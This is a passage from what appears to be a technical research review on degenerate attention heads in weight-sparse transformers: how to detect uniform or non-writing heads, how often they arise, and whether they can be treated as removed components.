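The model trained on C4 improved on similar text but got worse on the test prompts. Schallon plausibly attributes this to the model specialising in its training data, but that also makes the improvement hard to interpret. Some of it could come from the extra training on C4 rather than the revived heads, and Schallon doesn't report the perplexity of a model trained equally long without new weights. In another experiment, Schallon reinitialised 18 more heads, 14 of them healthy, and perplexity on the training data temporarily fell below the level reached by repairing collapsed heads alone. New weights thus seem to help even in heads that haven't collapsed.

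The same procedure would probably fail in a weight-sparse model. Setting the output weights to zero is harmless in BLOOM because they can start growing at the next step. Under top-k masking, they would have to exceed the cut-off in one update, and until they did, the new query, key and value weights would get no gradient. Those new weights would also have to be large enough to survive the mask, and each one that did would displace a weight from another head. A version for sparse models could temporarily exempt the head from masking, or give it a few output weights just above the cut-off.

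Researchers already revive neurons during training in a similar way. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which limits how many MLP neurons can be active at once but keeps the weights dense, checks for dead neurons every 1,000 steps and gives them new random weights. Dead neurons were rare in MLP layers up to 16 times as wide as the residual stream, but became more common in wider layers that allowed few active neurons. A check based on how often a neuron is active wouldn't identify a degenerate head. A uniform head is active at every token, and a head without output weights can still have large queries, keys and values. Gao and colleagues suggest better reinitialisation for their dead neurons, but haven't reported trying it on neurons or heads.

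## How can a degenerate head be recognised?

Inspecting a head's weights can prove that it is degenerate, because a missing weight is missing for every text. Measurements on text can't prove this, since a head that looks constant on one sample may respond to other text. They can, however, reveal heads that have all the necessary weights but hardly use them. A reliable check therefore starts with the weights, then measures the head on text, and finally replaces parts of its computation to see what changes.

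Suitable models are public. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* provides the weights behind Gao and colleagues' results, with code for loading them and recording activations. The release includes the 118-million-parameter model with the string-closing circuit, the 475-million-parameter model with the bracket-counting circuit, a series of models with different sizes and densities, and three dense models for comparison. The string-closing model is older and was trained somewhat differently, so results from it may not carry over to the others.

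### Match the channels

The first step is to divide a layer's query, key, value and output matrices into head slices, after separating the first three if the code stores them together. With 16 channels per head and heads numbered from 0, head $h$ uses columns $16h$ to $16h+15$ of the query, key and value matrices, the same-numbered entries of their biases, and the same-numbered rows of the output matrix. Some implementations store the transposed matrices, which swaps rows and columns.

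The next step is to check whether each channel has a working partner, since a head with four nonempty slices can still be degenerate if its channels don't match:

| Pair | Weights on both sides | Only a bias on one side | Nothing on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Can compare tokens | A query bias can still favour certain tokens; a key bias has no effect without a sink | No effect on the scores |
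| Value and output | Can carry content | A value bias adds a constant | Writes nothing |

A head is uniform if no channel has both key weights and a nonzero query, and non-writing if no channel has both value and output weights. Heads with a lone bias or a learned sink also need to be checked on text.

Heads that Gao and colleagues have explained can serve as test cases. Head 82 in layer 10 of the string-closing model should have a working query-key pair in channel 1 and a working value-output pair in channel 0. Head 125 in layer 2 of the bracket-counting model should have a working value-output pair in channel 12. Clearing the output slice of a working head in a copy of the model gives a test case with a known fault, which the procedure should label a non-writing head.

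### Trace the signal

A matched pair is still useless if it reads a residual channel that is always zero. A forward pass through the weights finds these cases:

1. List the residual channels in which at least one token embedding is nonzero, and add any channels that hold position vectors.
2. In the first layer, ignore every weight that reads a channel not on the list, and match each head's channels again.
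3. Add every channel that the layer can write to. A head can write through a working value-output pair or a value bias, an MLP neuron can write if it has a bias or reads a listed channel, and the layer's output bias can write by itself.
4. Repeat for each later layer with the longer list.

Suppose the embeddings fill only channels 1 and 2. A first-layer head whose only value weight reads channel 3 writes nothing. If the MLP layer after it writes to channel 3, a later head with the same value weight could carry a signal.

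The trace is exact for channels that are never added to the list, because RMSNorm leaves zeros at zero. The trace can omit one unusual component of these models, a dense table that adjusts the final prediction using only the latest token, because the table's output bypasses the residual stream. Gao and colleagues added this table so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to memorise common token pairs.

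A similar trace can run backwards from the channels used for the final prediction. If a head writes only to channels that no later component reads, it can affect the prediction only through RMSNorm.

A listed channel may still carry no signal in practice, because Gao and colleagues also apply the activation cut-off to what a layer reads from the residual stream and to what it adds back. A weak signal can have a complete path through the weights even though the cut-off always removes it. This can be detected only by running the model on text.

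### Measure attention and output

These measurements need a varied sample of held-out code, ideally hundreds of contexts at the model's full length. They should use activations recorded after the cut-off.

**Entropy.** This measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Dividing by the maximum possible entropy at token $i$ gives

$$h_i = -\frac{1}{\ln i}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\ln a_{ij},$$

which is 1 for uniform attention and 0 when all attention goes to one token. Without the division, a uniform head would score 2.77 at token 16 and 5.55 at token 256, so its average would depend on the length of the text. Li and colleagues normalise entropy in this way and measure it only in the second half of each text. In a model with a learned sink, the attention weights first need rescaling so that they sum to one. Their original total needs a separate record, because it can depend on the text even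 when every token gets an equal share.

Attention can be uneven even when its normalised entropy is near 1. If one of 256 tokens gets ten times as much attention as each of the others, the normalised entropy is still 0.99. That token could have a large effect on the head's output if its value vector is also large.

**Variation across texts.** Uniform and fixed-pattern heads have the same attention weights for every text of a given length. Li and colleagues measure departures from this with a variance,

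$$\frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\big(a^{(n)}_{ij} - \bar a_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of texts, $T$ their length and $\bar a_{ij}$ the average weight. They point out that the result also depends on how concentrated the attention is. Spreading attention over many tokens makes each weight small, so even large relative changes add little to the variance. In their dense model, variance and normalised entropy had a rank correlation of −0.80.

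Their other measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the average pattern, depends on the ratio of each attention weight to its average. Two hypothetical heads show the difference at token 256. One gives half the tokens three times as much attention as the other half, and the favoured half changes from text to text. The other splits its attention between the previous token and the current one, giving them 90% and 10% in half the texts and 80% and 20% in the rest.

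| Head | Squared difference from the average, summed over tokens | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad attention that changes with the text | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| Narrow attention that barely changes | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The first head looks more fixed because its variance is lower, although its attention depends much more on the text. A fixed-pattern head should score near zero on both measures.

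**Output.** The useful measure is the average length of $o_i$, the vector a head writes after multiplication by $W_O$. The variation of $o_i$ around its mean also matters, because a head that always writes the same nonzero vector has a nonzero average length but no variation. If a sink makes that vector grow with position, the variation should be measured around a separate mean for each position.

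Even $o_i$ can overstate what a head contributes. The cut-off applies to the combined output of all heads in a layer, so it can remove this head's output entirely when other heads have larger outputs. A stricter measurement compares what the layer adds to the residual stream with and without the head.

### Why attention maps are not enough

Schallon diagnosed collapsed heads in BLOOM from one prompt, using only their entropy and the share of attention on the first token, and reports that other prompts gave stable results. This can work for heads that attend mostly to the first token. But one prompt can't show whether a pattern varies with the text, and a head with no output weights could look healthy by both measures.

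*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* tests how well different measurements identify heads that a model doesn't need. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 scores in 14 dense models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six of the scores are:

- the average attention on the first token
- the entropy of the attention weights, with low values counting as inactive
- the length of the first token's value vector
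- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output

The other six are the same quantities divided by the layer average. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, the researchers scored every head and zeroed those beyond a threshold, so the zeroed heads could differ between questions.

Selecting heads by first-token attention made it possible to zero an average of 4.6% of them while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. Using the best of the other scores for each model raised this to 12.2%. Average output length relative to the layer was the best score, ranking first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. The 12.2% is somewhat optimistic because the best score for each model was picked after seeing the results, but the same approach gave 21.4% and 14.5% on two other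 benchmarks.

The threshold for relative output length also needed less adjustment between datasets. To flag 15% of the heads in one model, the threshold for first-token attention had to be 0.08 on MMLU and 0.27 on a test of physical common sense. The output-length threshold stayed between 0.43 and 0.48 on three benchmarks.

Strong first-token attention can still help identify degenerate heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed single heads in three dense models. Zeroing those with the most first-token attention had little effect on MMLU accuracy. Many heads without this pattern may be just as dispensable, which would explain why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found more dispensable heads by looking at outputs.

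Their method needs two changes for weight-sparse models. One is to measure a head's output after $W_O$, where they measured it before. The choice made little difference in the three dense models they checked both ways, where they could zero 8.6% of heads using the output before $W_O$ and 8.3% using the output after it. In a sparse model, however, a head with an empty output slice can have large averaged values but write nothing, and the original score would count it as active.

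They also chose not to look for overly uniform attention, because heads in early layers often show it and early layers tend to be important. A uniform head with a sizeable output would therefore correctly count as active under their scores, but the scores wouldn't show that its attention is degenerate. A search for degenerate heads therefore also has to measure entropy.

Averaging over heads can also mislead, because a deleted head writes nothing but still adds a uniform attention map to the average. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, deleted heads from GPT-2 by zeroing all four slices, without retraining. Deleting the 70% of heads with the smallest query weights raised mean attention entropy from 2.01 to 3.56 nats and cut the mean share of attention on the first token from 0.42 to 0.10, which could look as if GPT-2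 had started to attend more broadly. Deleting 70% of heads at random raised the entropy almost as much, to 3.54 nats.

The deleted heads are easy to recognise individually. In a task where GPT-2 must choose between two names, they gave 0.067 of their attention to the correct name and 0.133 to the other. Equal weights over 15 tokens would produce these shares, because the wrong name appears twice. From their attention maps alone, the heads would appear to compute a running mean, and only the missing output shows that they do nothing.

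Average entropy can also rise only slightly when a model is badly damaged. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka instead removed 30% of the MLP neurons, mean entropy rose by only 0.17 nats, but accuracy on the names task fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. One head that normally copies the correct name gave that name 5% of its attention and the wrong name 65%. This head selects the wrong tokens, but it isn't degenerate, since it still selects tokens and writes information about them.

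### Replace parts of the head

The final step makes four replacements, one head at a time:

- **Uniform attention:** give every visible token the same weight, keeping the total unchanged if the model has a sink.
- **Average pattern:** replace each attention weight with its average over many texts, as Hassid and colleagues did in dense models.
- **Mean output:** replace what the head writes with its average.
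- **Zero output:** remove what the head writes.

Each type of head has its own pattern of results:

| Does the head's output change? | Uniform attention | Average pattern | Mean output | Zero output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-pattern head | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform head | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-writing head with a constant | No | No | No | Yes |
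| Non-writing head without a constant | No | No | No | No |

The replacements should act on the head's attention or output, not on its weights, because clearing weights can also affect other heads through the shared activation cut-off.

A test for degeneracy should measure the change in loss as well as the change in output. If no later layer uses what a head computes, the replacements can change the head's output without changing the loss. Such a head is dispensable but not degenerate. A useful head can also appear dispensable if another head performs the same function, as with heads 125 and 85 in the bracket-counting model.

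The differences in loss can be tiny, like the 0.000026 nats per token from fixing the string-closing head's query. If the loss at individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, comparing two models on separate samples with a standard error of 0.00001 nats would take about 80 billion tokens per sample, more than twice the 35 billion in Gao and colleagues' dataset. Running both models on the same text and subtracting the losses token by token removes most of this noise.

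Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing an activation with its mean is a weaker test than replacing it with values from other texts, and that their circuits had more difficulty passing the stronger test. If replacing a head's output with its mean doesn't change the loss, the next step in testing whether its variation matters is to replace it with the head's output from a randomly chosen text. If the head always writes the same constant, neither replacement changes the loss.

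Trying all four replacements on every head of a model with 8 layers of 128 heads would take 4,096 evaluations, but the earlier measurements can narrow the search. Li and colleagues tried the average pattern on individual heads in their dense model and compared the rise in loss with several predictors. Among the 118 heads whose average pattern fitted their compact formula well, the rise in loss had a rank correlation of 0.72 with attention variance and 0.65 with output size after $W_O$. The best predictor, at 0.81, was how much the replacement changed the direction of the residual stream vector, which reflects both the change in attention and what the head writes.

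Testing heads one at a time can understate the effect of replacing them together. In the same experiment, replacing a single head from the lowest-variance quarter raised perplexity by 0.058% on average. For 36 heads, that would add up to about 2%, but replacing 36 low-variance heads together raised perplexity by 5.1%. Exactly degenerate heads don't have this problem, because if each replacement leaves its head's output unchanged for every input, making all the replacements together changes nothing either. Replacing all the flagged heads at once is therefore a good final check. If the loss changes by more than rounding error, at least one of them is not exactly degenerate.

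## How often do degenerate heads arise?

There appears to be no published count of uniform or non-writing heads for any weight-sparse transformer. If the nonzero weights were placed at random, whole heads would almost never become degenerate, even at a density of 0.001. However, a training log from one released model lists about three quarters of its query-key channels as dead, far more than chance would produce. A rough estimate from this log is that 2% of the model's heads attend uniformly, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to three quarters. There is no similar evidence for non-writing heads.

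### What chance alone would do

Take a model of width 2048 with 16 channels per head and a density of 0.001. A head slice has 32,768 entries, of which about 33 survive on average. If each entry survived independently, the chance of an empty slice would be

$$0.999^{32768} \approx 6 \times 10^{-15}.$$

A model with eight layers of 128 heads has only 4,096 slices, so chance would practically never empty one.

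Single channels are much more vulnerable. A query channel has 2,048 incoming entries and keeps about two of them, so the chance that it keeps none is $0.999^{2048} \approx 0.13$. A query-key pair fails if either side is empty, which has a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^2 \approx 0.24.$$

The average head would therefore have about four failed query-key pairs out of 16, and about four failed value-output pairs. Only about 1% of heads would have all 16 query-key pairs intact.

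Ignoring biases, a head becomes uniform when all 16 query-key pairs fail, which has a probability of $0.24^{16}$, or about $10^{-10}$. This is roughly 10,000 times the probability of an empty query or key slice, but still negligible. If we also count non-writing heads, about one model in four million would contain a degenerate head.

These odds change quickly at lower densities:

| Density | Average weights per channel | Query-key pairs that fail | Expected uniform heads out of 1,024 |
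|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0078 (1 in 128) | 16 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 0.001 | 2 | 24% | 0.0000001 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 59% | 0.2 |
| 0.00025 | 0.5 | 84% | 62 |

The last row also describes a single head that gets only a quarter of the average number of weights. It would have about eight query weights and eight key weights instead of 33 of each, and a 6% chance of being uniform. At a density of 0.001, the number of degenerate heads therefore depends mainly on how unevenly the heads share the surviving weights.

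Gao and colleagues require at least four nonzero weights per channel. This would prevent empty channels, but at this density there are too few nonzero weights to give every channel four.

### How sparse the released models are

It isn't clear that any released model combines this width with this density. Gao and colleagues don't say whether their sparsest models have the width of 2048 that they use in most experiments.

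The names of the released models offer some clues. OpenAI labels each model in its main series with a size factor, the number of nonzero weights and the activation sparsity. The size factor is relative to an unspecified baseline. At the smallest size, the largest number of nonzero weights is 7.4 million, which matches the total number of parameters in an eight-layer model of width 256. If that is the baseline and the size factor multiplies its width, the densities of some models follow:

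| Model | Width | Nonzero weights | Density of the attention matrices | Average weights per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size factor 4 | 1,024 | 0.9 million | About 0.8% | 8 |
| Four-layer model with a training log | 2,048 | 2.3 million | 0.8% | 16 |
| Size factor 16 | 4,096 | 7.4 million | About 0.4% | 16 |

The figures for the four-layer model come from its training log, so they don't depend on the guess about the baseline.

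With an average of eight weights per channel, fewer than one query-key pair in a thousand would break by chance, and with 16, practically none would. Other released models may be sparser, but these three are dense enough for every channel to have at least four weights.

Models used in later research also have more than one nonzero weight in a thousand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say the model they took from Gao and colleagues is about 99% sparse. Their second sparse model, from the replication on natural-language text, is about 98% sparse. Counting degenerate heads in either model wouldn't show what happens at a density of 0.001.

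### A log of dead query-key channels

The OpenAI release also includes training metrics for its models. One log covers a four-layer sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained alongside a dense one, with extra components that translate between the activations of the two. It records the number of "dead" query-key channels in each layer. These are the final counts, after 32 billion tokens of training:

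| Layer | Dead query-key channels | Share of 2,048 | Uniform heads expected out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,546 | 75% | 1.4 |
| Second | 1,711 | 84% | 7.2 |
| Third | 1,610 | 79% | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 1,299 | 63% | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated rather than logged. The calculation assumes that each layer has 128 heads of 16 channels and that dead channels fall at random among them. Under these assumptions, about 11 of the model's 512 heads would have no working query-key channel.

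The actual number of uniform heads depends on how the dead channels are distributed. If they were concentrated in as few heads as possible, 383 heads would have no working channel. If they were spread as evenly as possible, every head would keep at least two working channels, so none would be uniform.

The counts are far higher than expected by chance. Dividing the weight budget evenly would give the average query or key channel 16 weights, but randomly placed weights would break three quarters of the pairs only if that average were about 0.7. Either most of the query and key weights are concentrated in a minority of channels, or the two matrices have far fewer weights than an even division would give them.

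The second explanation is possible if the mask ranks a layer's query, key and value weights together, because the layer could then lose most of its query-key channels while its value channels remain well connected. The log gives a single density for all three, which is consistent with ranking them together.

The log doesn't define "dead", which leaves at least three possible readings:

- **No weights.** A channel may count as dead if its query or key side is empty. This is hard to reconcile with the minimum of four weights per channel, unless Gao and colleagues didn't apply the minimum to queries and keys in this model.
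- **No activity.** A channel may have weights but never pass the activation cut-off, or never be active in both the query and the key. A head with only such channels would attend uniformly in practice, but an inspection of its weights wouldn't reveal this.
- **Separate counts.** The log may count query channels and key channels individually, out of 4,096 per layer. With random placement, the expected number of uniform heads would then be less than one in the whole model.

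The dead channels seem to result from training rather than the initial weights. The log of a similar run shows none in any layer during the first 500 steps, when the model was still fully dense. The log that lists thousands of dead query-key channels at the end of training also lists all 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer as alive. If "alive" only means that a neuron has weights, the minimum of four weights per neuron would explain this, and the log wouldn't contradict Gao and colleagues' report that their training leaves many dead neurons.

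The log has no count of value-output channels, so it gives no comparable estimate for non-writing heads. At least one log from the main series of models also lacks the query-key count.

Biases are less sparse than weights in this model, which affects what a head does after it loses a slice. One bias in 16 is nonzero, so a layer has 384 nonzero query, key and value biases. If these are spread uniformly at random, each head has one of each kind on average. A head that lost all its query weights would then have a 64% chance of keeping at least one query bias, and could still select tokens by content if the matching key channel worked. Many heads without value weights would write a constant instead of nothing.

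### A shared cut-off magnifies small differences

The mask compares weights across all the heads in a layer, so a head whose weights are slightly smaller than average can lose nearly all of them. Suppose that the weights in each head follow a normal distribution around zero, and that a single masking step keeps the largest 0.1%. In an average head, a weight must be at least 3.29 standard deviations from zero to survive. If the weights in another head are typically 20% smaller, the same cut-off is 4.11 of that head's standard deviations, and far fewer weights exceed it:

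| Typical size of the head's query and key weights | Query weights left | Chance that no query-key pair works |
|---|---|---|
| 20% below average | 1.3 | 91% |
| 10% below average | 8.4 | 5% |
| Average | 33 | About $10^{-10}$ |
| 20% above average | 200 | Practically zero |

The effect is weaker at higher densities. When the mask keeps one weight in 128, a head with weights 20% below average still has about 29 query weights. Its weights would have to be roughly 40% below average for it to have fewer than one.

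This calculation probably exaggerates the effect in real training. Gao and colleagues lower the density gradually, so training has time to strengthen the weights that a useful head depends on. Trained weights may also have more extreme values than a normal distribution, in which case a head with smaller weights would keep more of them than the table suggests. However, the calculation treats the weights within a head as independent. If the largest weights belong to only a few channels, more of the other channels will be empty.

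Published circuits give little evidence of how evenly weights are spread. Gao and colleagues describe one that tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value, and a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels, which have 100 connections to the rest of the network. Each channel has two sides, so this is about seven connections per side. That would be more than three times the average if the model's density were 0.001, but less than half the average if it were 1 in 128. The model's documentation doesn't give its density. Channels in a known circuit are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are included for doing something useful.

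Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's weight-level research reports statistics only for MLP weights, so it doesn't fill this gap. But one of their case studies shows why counting surviving weights can be misleading. A neuron that responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has 86 nonzero input weights. They analysed the 20 with the strongest effects and found that removing any one of the other 66 had an effect too small to measure. If attention channels are similar, a head could have many surviving weights and still be close to degenerate.

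### What dense models suggest about uneven heads

There is some evidence that weight sizes differ between heads in ordinary models. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which heads to remove from a dense model from its weights alone. For each attention channel, the method measures the overall size of the query, key, value and output weights. It then finds channels more than two standard deviations above the layer's average and scores each head by how far its channels exceed that limit. The heads with the lowest scores are removed first.

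The results varied between models. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia text after removing an eighth of the heads, where lower is better:

| Model | Chosen by weight size | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 7.27 | 7.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 18.5 | 25.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.4 | 11.1 |

Dewage and colleagues conclude that a minority of heads have unusually large weights, most clearly in OPT-6.7B and RoBERTa-large, and that weight sizes may be more even across heads in LLaMA-3-8B. But they infer this mainly from how well the pruning worked, and don't report how weight sizes are distributed across heads. The pruning could also fail in a model with very uneven heads if the heads with small weights were important.

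The number of heads that score zero would be more direct evidence. A head in OPT-6.7B has 128 channels. If channel sizes followed a normal distribution and large channels were scattered at random, each head would have about 12 large channels, three in each of its four slices, and only about one head in 100,000 would have none. A sizeable number of zero scores would therefore show that large weights cluster in particular heads, but Dewage and colleagues don't say how many there were.

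A head with small weights can still be important. When Dewage and colleagues removed half the heads of LLaMA-3-8B according to weight size, perplexity rose to 7,227. When they chose the heads using gradients, which estimate how much each weight matters to the loss, perplexity was 47.9. If weight size is an equally poor guide during sparse training, a magnitude-based mask could also empty useful heads. Unlike in that experiment, though, sparse training continues after each masking step, so the model can strengthen the surviving weights or move the head's function to another head.

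Training can also remove many heads if it directly penalises keeping them. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita et al., 2019) gave each head in a translation model a trainable gate and added a penalty for gates that stayed open. In an English-to-Russian model, this removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The remaining heads included specialised ones that attended to particular positions, grammatical relations or rare words. Top-k masking has no such penalty, because it limits the number of weights and not the number of heads. Keeping 33 weights in one head counts the same towards that limit as keeping one weight in each of 33 heads.

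Rates like this one, or the 12% of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero in dense models, are therefore poor estimates for sparse models. They measure how many heads are unnecessary, and most of those heads still have working weights. The heads also differ in size. A layer of OPT-6.7B has 32 heads with 128 channels each, whereas a typical layer in Gao and colleagues' models has 128 heads with 16 channels each. If each channel failed independently with 80% probability, about 3% of the 16-channel heads would lose every channel, but practically none of the 128-channel heads would.

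## Should a degenerate head be treated as a removed component?

Only some degenerate heads should count as removed. Deleting a head doesn't change what the model computes if the head writes nothing, or if it always writes the same constant and that constant is moved into a bias. A uniform or fixed-pattern head usually still passes on information about the text, so deleting it changes the model's predictions, though the change can be small. In a dense model, deleting the heads whose attention varied least hurt performance only slightly more than fixing their attention patterns.

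### A test for removal

A head counts as removed if deleting it leaves the model's output unchanged for every text, after adding a constant vector to the layer's output bias if necessary.

Similar rules exist for much simpler networks. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units and asks when a smaller network can compute exactly the same function. A result by Sussmann from 1992 gives the answer:

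- A unit with no outgoing weight contributes nothing, so deleting it is harmless.
- A unit with no incoming weight contributes a constant, so deleting it is harmless once the output bias includes that constant.
- Two units with the same incoming weight and bias can merge into one, which takes the sum of their outgoing weights. Units whose incoming weights and biases are exact opposites can merge in a similar way.

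If none of these conditions holds, no smaller network computes the same function. The first condition corresponds to a head with an empty output slice, and the second to a head with an empty value slice. The merging condition has a counterpart for uniform heads.

*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the rule about constants to deeper networks. Its algorithm removes units whose output is constant over a chosen set of inputs and adjusts the remaining biases to preserve the network's output on those inputs. For a language model, the natural choice is the set of all texts. A head whose value weights read only a residual channel that is zero for every text can therefore be removed, even though it would write something if that channel were active.

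These are the results for each kind of head, leaving aside the activation cut-off:

| Head | Removed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights empty | Yes | It writes nothing |
| Value weights and value bias both zero | Yes | It writes nothing |
| Value weights empty, value bias nonzero, ordinary softmax | Yes | The output bias can supply its constant |
| The same head with a learned sink | Usually not | The amount it writes varies with the text or the position |
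| Uniform or fixed-pattern head with working values | No, unless its output has no effect on later layers | The average it writes varies with the text |

A head can be degenerate in both its attention and its output and still fail the test because no single constant can replace it. For example, if a head has a learned sink and a value bias but no query-key or value weights, its output is the same for every text but grows with position. A separate bias for each position could replace the head, but a standard attention layer has no such biases.

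In Gao and colleagues' models, heads share an activation cut-off. A silent head is therefore certain to count as a removed component only if its query, key and value slices and biases are also zero, and if the cut-off keeps the same number of entries as before the removal.

Testing one head at a time can miss heads that are removable together. If two uniform heads write exactly opposite vectors, deleting either one changes the model's output, but deleting both doesn't.

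### Merging uniform heads

Kim and Kim (2026) work out when heads can merge or cancel in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*. They study a single attention layer without biases, sinks or position encodings, and observe one number computed from its output at the last token. Their method groups heads with the same query-key product, adds up what each group's value and output weights contribute, and discards any group whose sum is zero. The remaining groups depend only on the function the layer computes, and two layers that give the same result for every three-token input have the same remaining groups. All uniform heads have a query-key product of zero, so they form one group.

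Heads with different query-key products can't merge, and a simple input shows why. Take one token followed by $m$ copies of another. Compared with an input containing only the repeated token, the output of head $h$ changes by

$$\frac{c_h\, r_h}{m + r_h},$$

where $c_h$ is the difference between the two tokens' values and $r_h$ is the exponential of the difference between their scores. As $m$ grows, the effect of the first token fades at a rate that depends on $r_h$. Heads with different values of $r_h$ therefore can't cancel at every $m$. A uniform head always has $r_h = 1$, so several uniform heads together change the output by

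$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_h c_h,$$

exactly as one head would.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result that also covers rotary embeddings. If all heads have nonzero score matrices and no two heads have the same score matrices, their outputs can't cancel on every input unless each head's output is always zero. With rotary embeddings, the score matrix depends on the distance between tokens, so two heads can be merged only if their score matrices match at every distance. The theorem doesn't cover uniform heads because their score matrices are zero.

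Exact mergers are rare in dense networks. Farrugia-Roberts notes that the weight settings that allow lossless compression have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting would practically never allow it. Tran and colleagues similarly assume in their main results that a head's matrices have full rank. Sparse training often breaks this assumption, because a single empty channel lowers the rank. A mask that sets weights to exactly zero can therefore make exact removals and mergers much more common.

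In a real weight-sparse layer, merging uniform heads also depends on these details:

- **Sinks.** A uniform head with a sink gives each token a weight of $1/(i + e^{\beta})$, so two heads merge exactly only if they have the same $\beta$. The difference may matter only early in the text. With $\beta = 0$ in one head and $\beta = 1$ in another, the second gives each token 13.5% less weight at token 10, but only 0.8% less at token 200.
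- **The activation cut-off.** A merger is safe if the new head keeps all the old value channels side by side, because the cut-off then ranks the same entries as before. Combining several channels into one changes those entries and can change which ones survive.
- **Head size.** Seven uniform heads with three working value channels each have 21 channels in total. They compute a single average, but may not fit into one head with 16 channels.

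Fixed-pattern heads can merge in the same way if their patterns are identical. This doesn't happen with ALiBi when every head in a layer has a different slope.

Uniform heads in different layers don't merge exactly, because they read different versions of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues approximated such a merger when they simplified their bracket-counting circuit by removing the third layer's contribution to the count and scaling up the second layer's to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, in which several concepts share the same components, and that it is safe only when the components are truly redundant.

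### Fixing a head's attention compared with deleting it

The removal test doesn't measure how much a head contributes. Li and colleagues provide better evidence on this with a method called Selective Attention Freezing, which replaces the attention of some heads with fixed patterns during training. They applied it to a dense 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads and a context of 4,096 tokens:

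1. They trained the model normally for half of its 5,000 updates.
2. They measured every head's attention on 32 texts and selected the 36 heads (25%) whose attention varied least.
3. They replaced each selected head's attention with its average pattern, approximated by a preference for each position and a preference for each distance. These heads no longer needed queries or keys.
4. They finished training with the patterns fixed. The selected heads' value and output weights continued to train, so each head could still learn what information to average and where to write it.

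Perplexity rose by 0.77%, from 23.86 to 24.05. Fixing half of the heads raised it by 2.49%. In a 1-billion-parameter model, fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.51%, although this figure comes from a single training run.

The model needed further training to adapt after Li and colleagues fixed the heads. Perplexity rose by about 0.7% when they did so at any point between 25% and 60% of the way through training, but by 8.2% when they did so at the end. The exact pattern mattered less than the timing. They tried five kinds of pattern at the halfway point, including one with random preferences for positions and distances, and perplexity rose by 0.66% to 0.78%. Letting the average patterns continue to train improved perplexity by only 0.01%.

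To find out whether the fixed heads were doing anything useful, Li and colleagues also deleted the same 36 heads outright. They compared the models after training on the same number of tokens and after training for the same time, since a model with fewer heads trains faster. In a later set of runs, they made the changes after 5,000 updates and trained for roughly another 2,500. These are the average perplexities from three training runs, where lower is better:

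| Treatment of 25% of heads | Halfway, equal tokens | Halfway, equal time | Later, equal tokens | Later, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attention) | 23.896 | 23.882 | 22.563 | 22.561 |
| Fix the steadiest heads | 24.054 | 23.991 | 22.923 | 22.895 |
| Delete the same heads | 24.088 | 23.909 | 23.019 | 22.953 |
| Fix randomly chosen heads | 24.202 | 24.178 | – | – |
| Delete heads by loss gradient | – | – | 22.865 | 22.798 |

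The later runs use a different evaluation set, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

With equal tokens, fixing the heads gave slightly lower perplexity than deleting them, so keeping their averages helped a little. In the halfway runs, fixing the heads raised perplexity by 0.66% and deleting them raised it by 0.81%, so keeping the averages avoided less than a fifth of the increase caused by deletion. The proportion was the same when Li and colleagues treated half of the heads.

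With equal time, deletion was better in the halfway runs because the smaller model completed more updates (5,267 versus 5,109). In the later runs, fixing the heads was better even with equal time. The timing of deletion also mattered in one run, where a model trained from the start without the deleted heads reached a perplexity of 22.683, compared with 23.049 when the heads were present for the first 5,000 updates. A sparse model that loses heads early may similarly learn to work without them.

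The method in the last row of the table uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a head's output became slightly stronger or weaker, then deletes the heads with the smallest effects. This gave lower perplexity than fixing the steadiest heads in both comparisons. In the equal-time runs, only 19 to 21 of the 36 heads it chose were also among the steadiest, so steady attention is a poor guide to which heads can be deleted. In the 1-billion-parameter model, fixing heads gave the lower perplexity, 12.509 compared with 12.529 for gradient-based deletion, but this was one run with equal tokens only.

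Perplexity can also miss a head's contribution to a particular task. Li and colleagues further trained the later, equal-time models to look up values in a list of eight key-value pairs, then tested them on longer lists. With 64 pairs, the model with fixed heads answered 54% of queries correctly, compared with 26% for ordinary attention and 27% to 29% for the models with deleted heads. But when the text became longer and still had only eight pairs, the models with deleted heads did slightly better. When the heads were fixed only after a model had learned the task, the model with fixed heads at first trailed at least one of the others at 32 pairs, but had the highest accuracy after 500 further updates.

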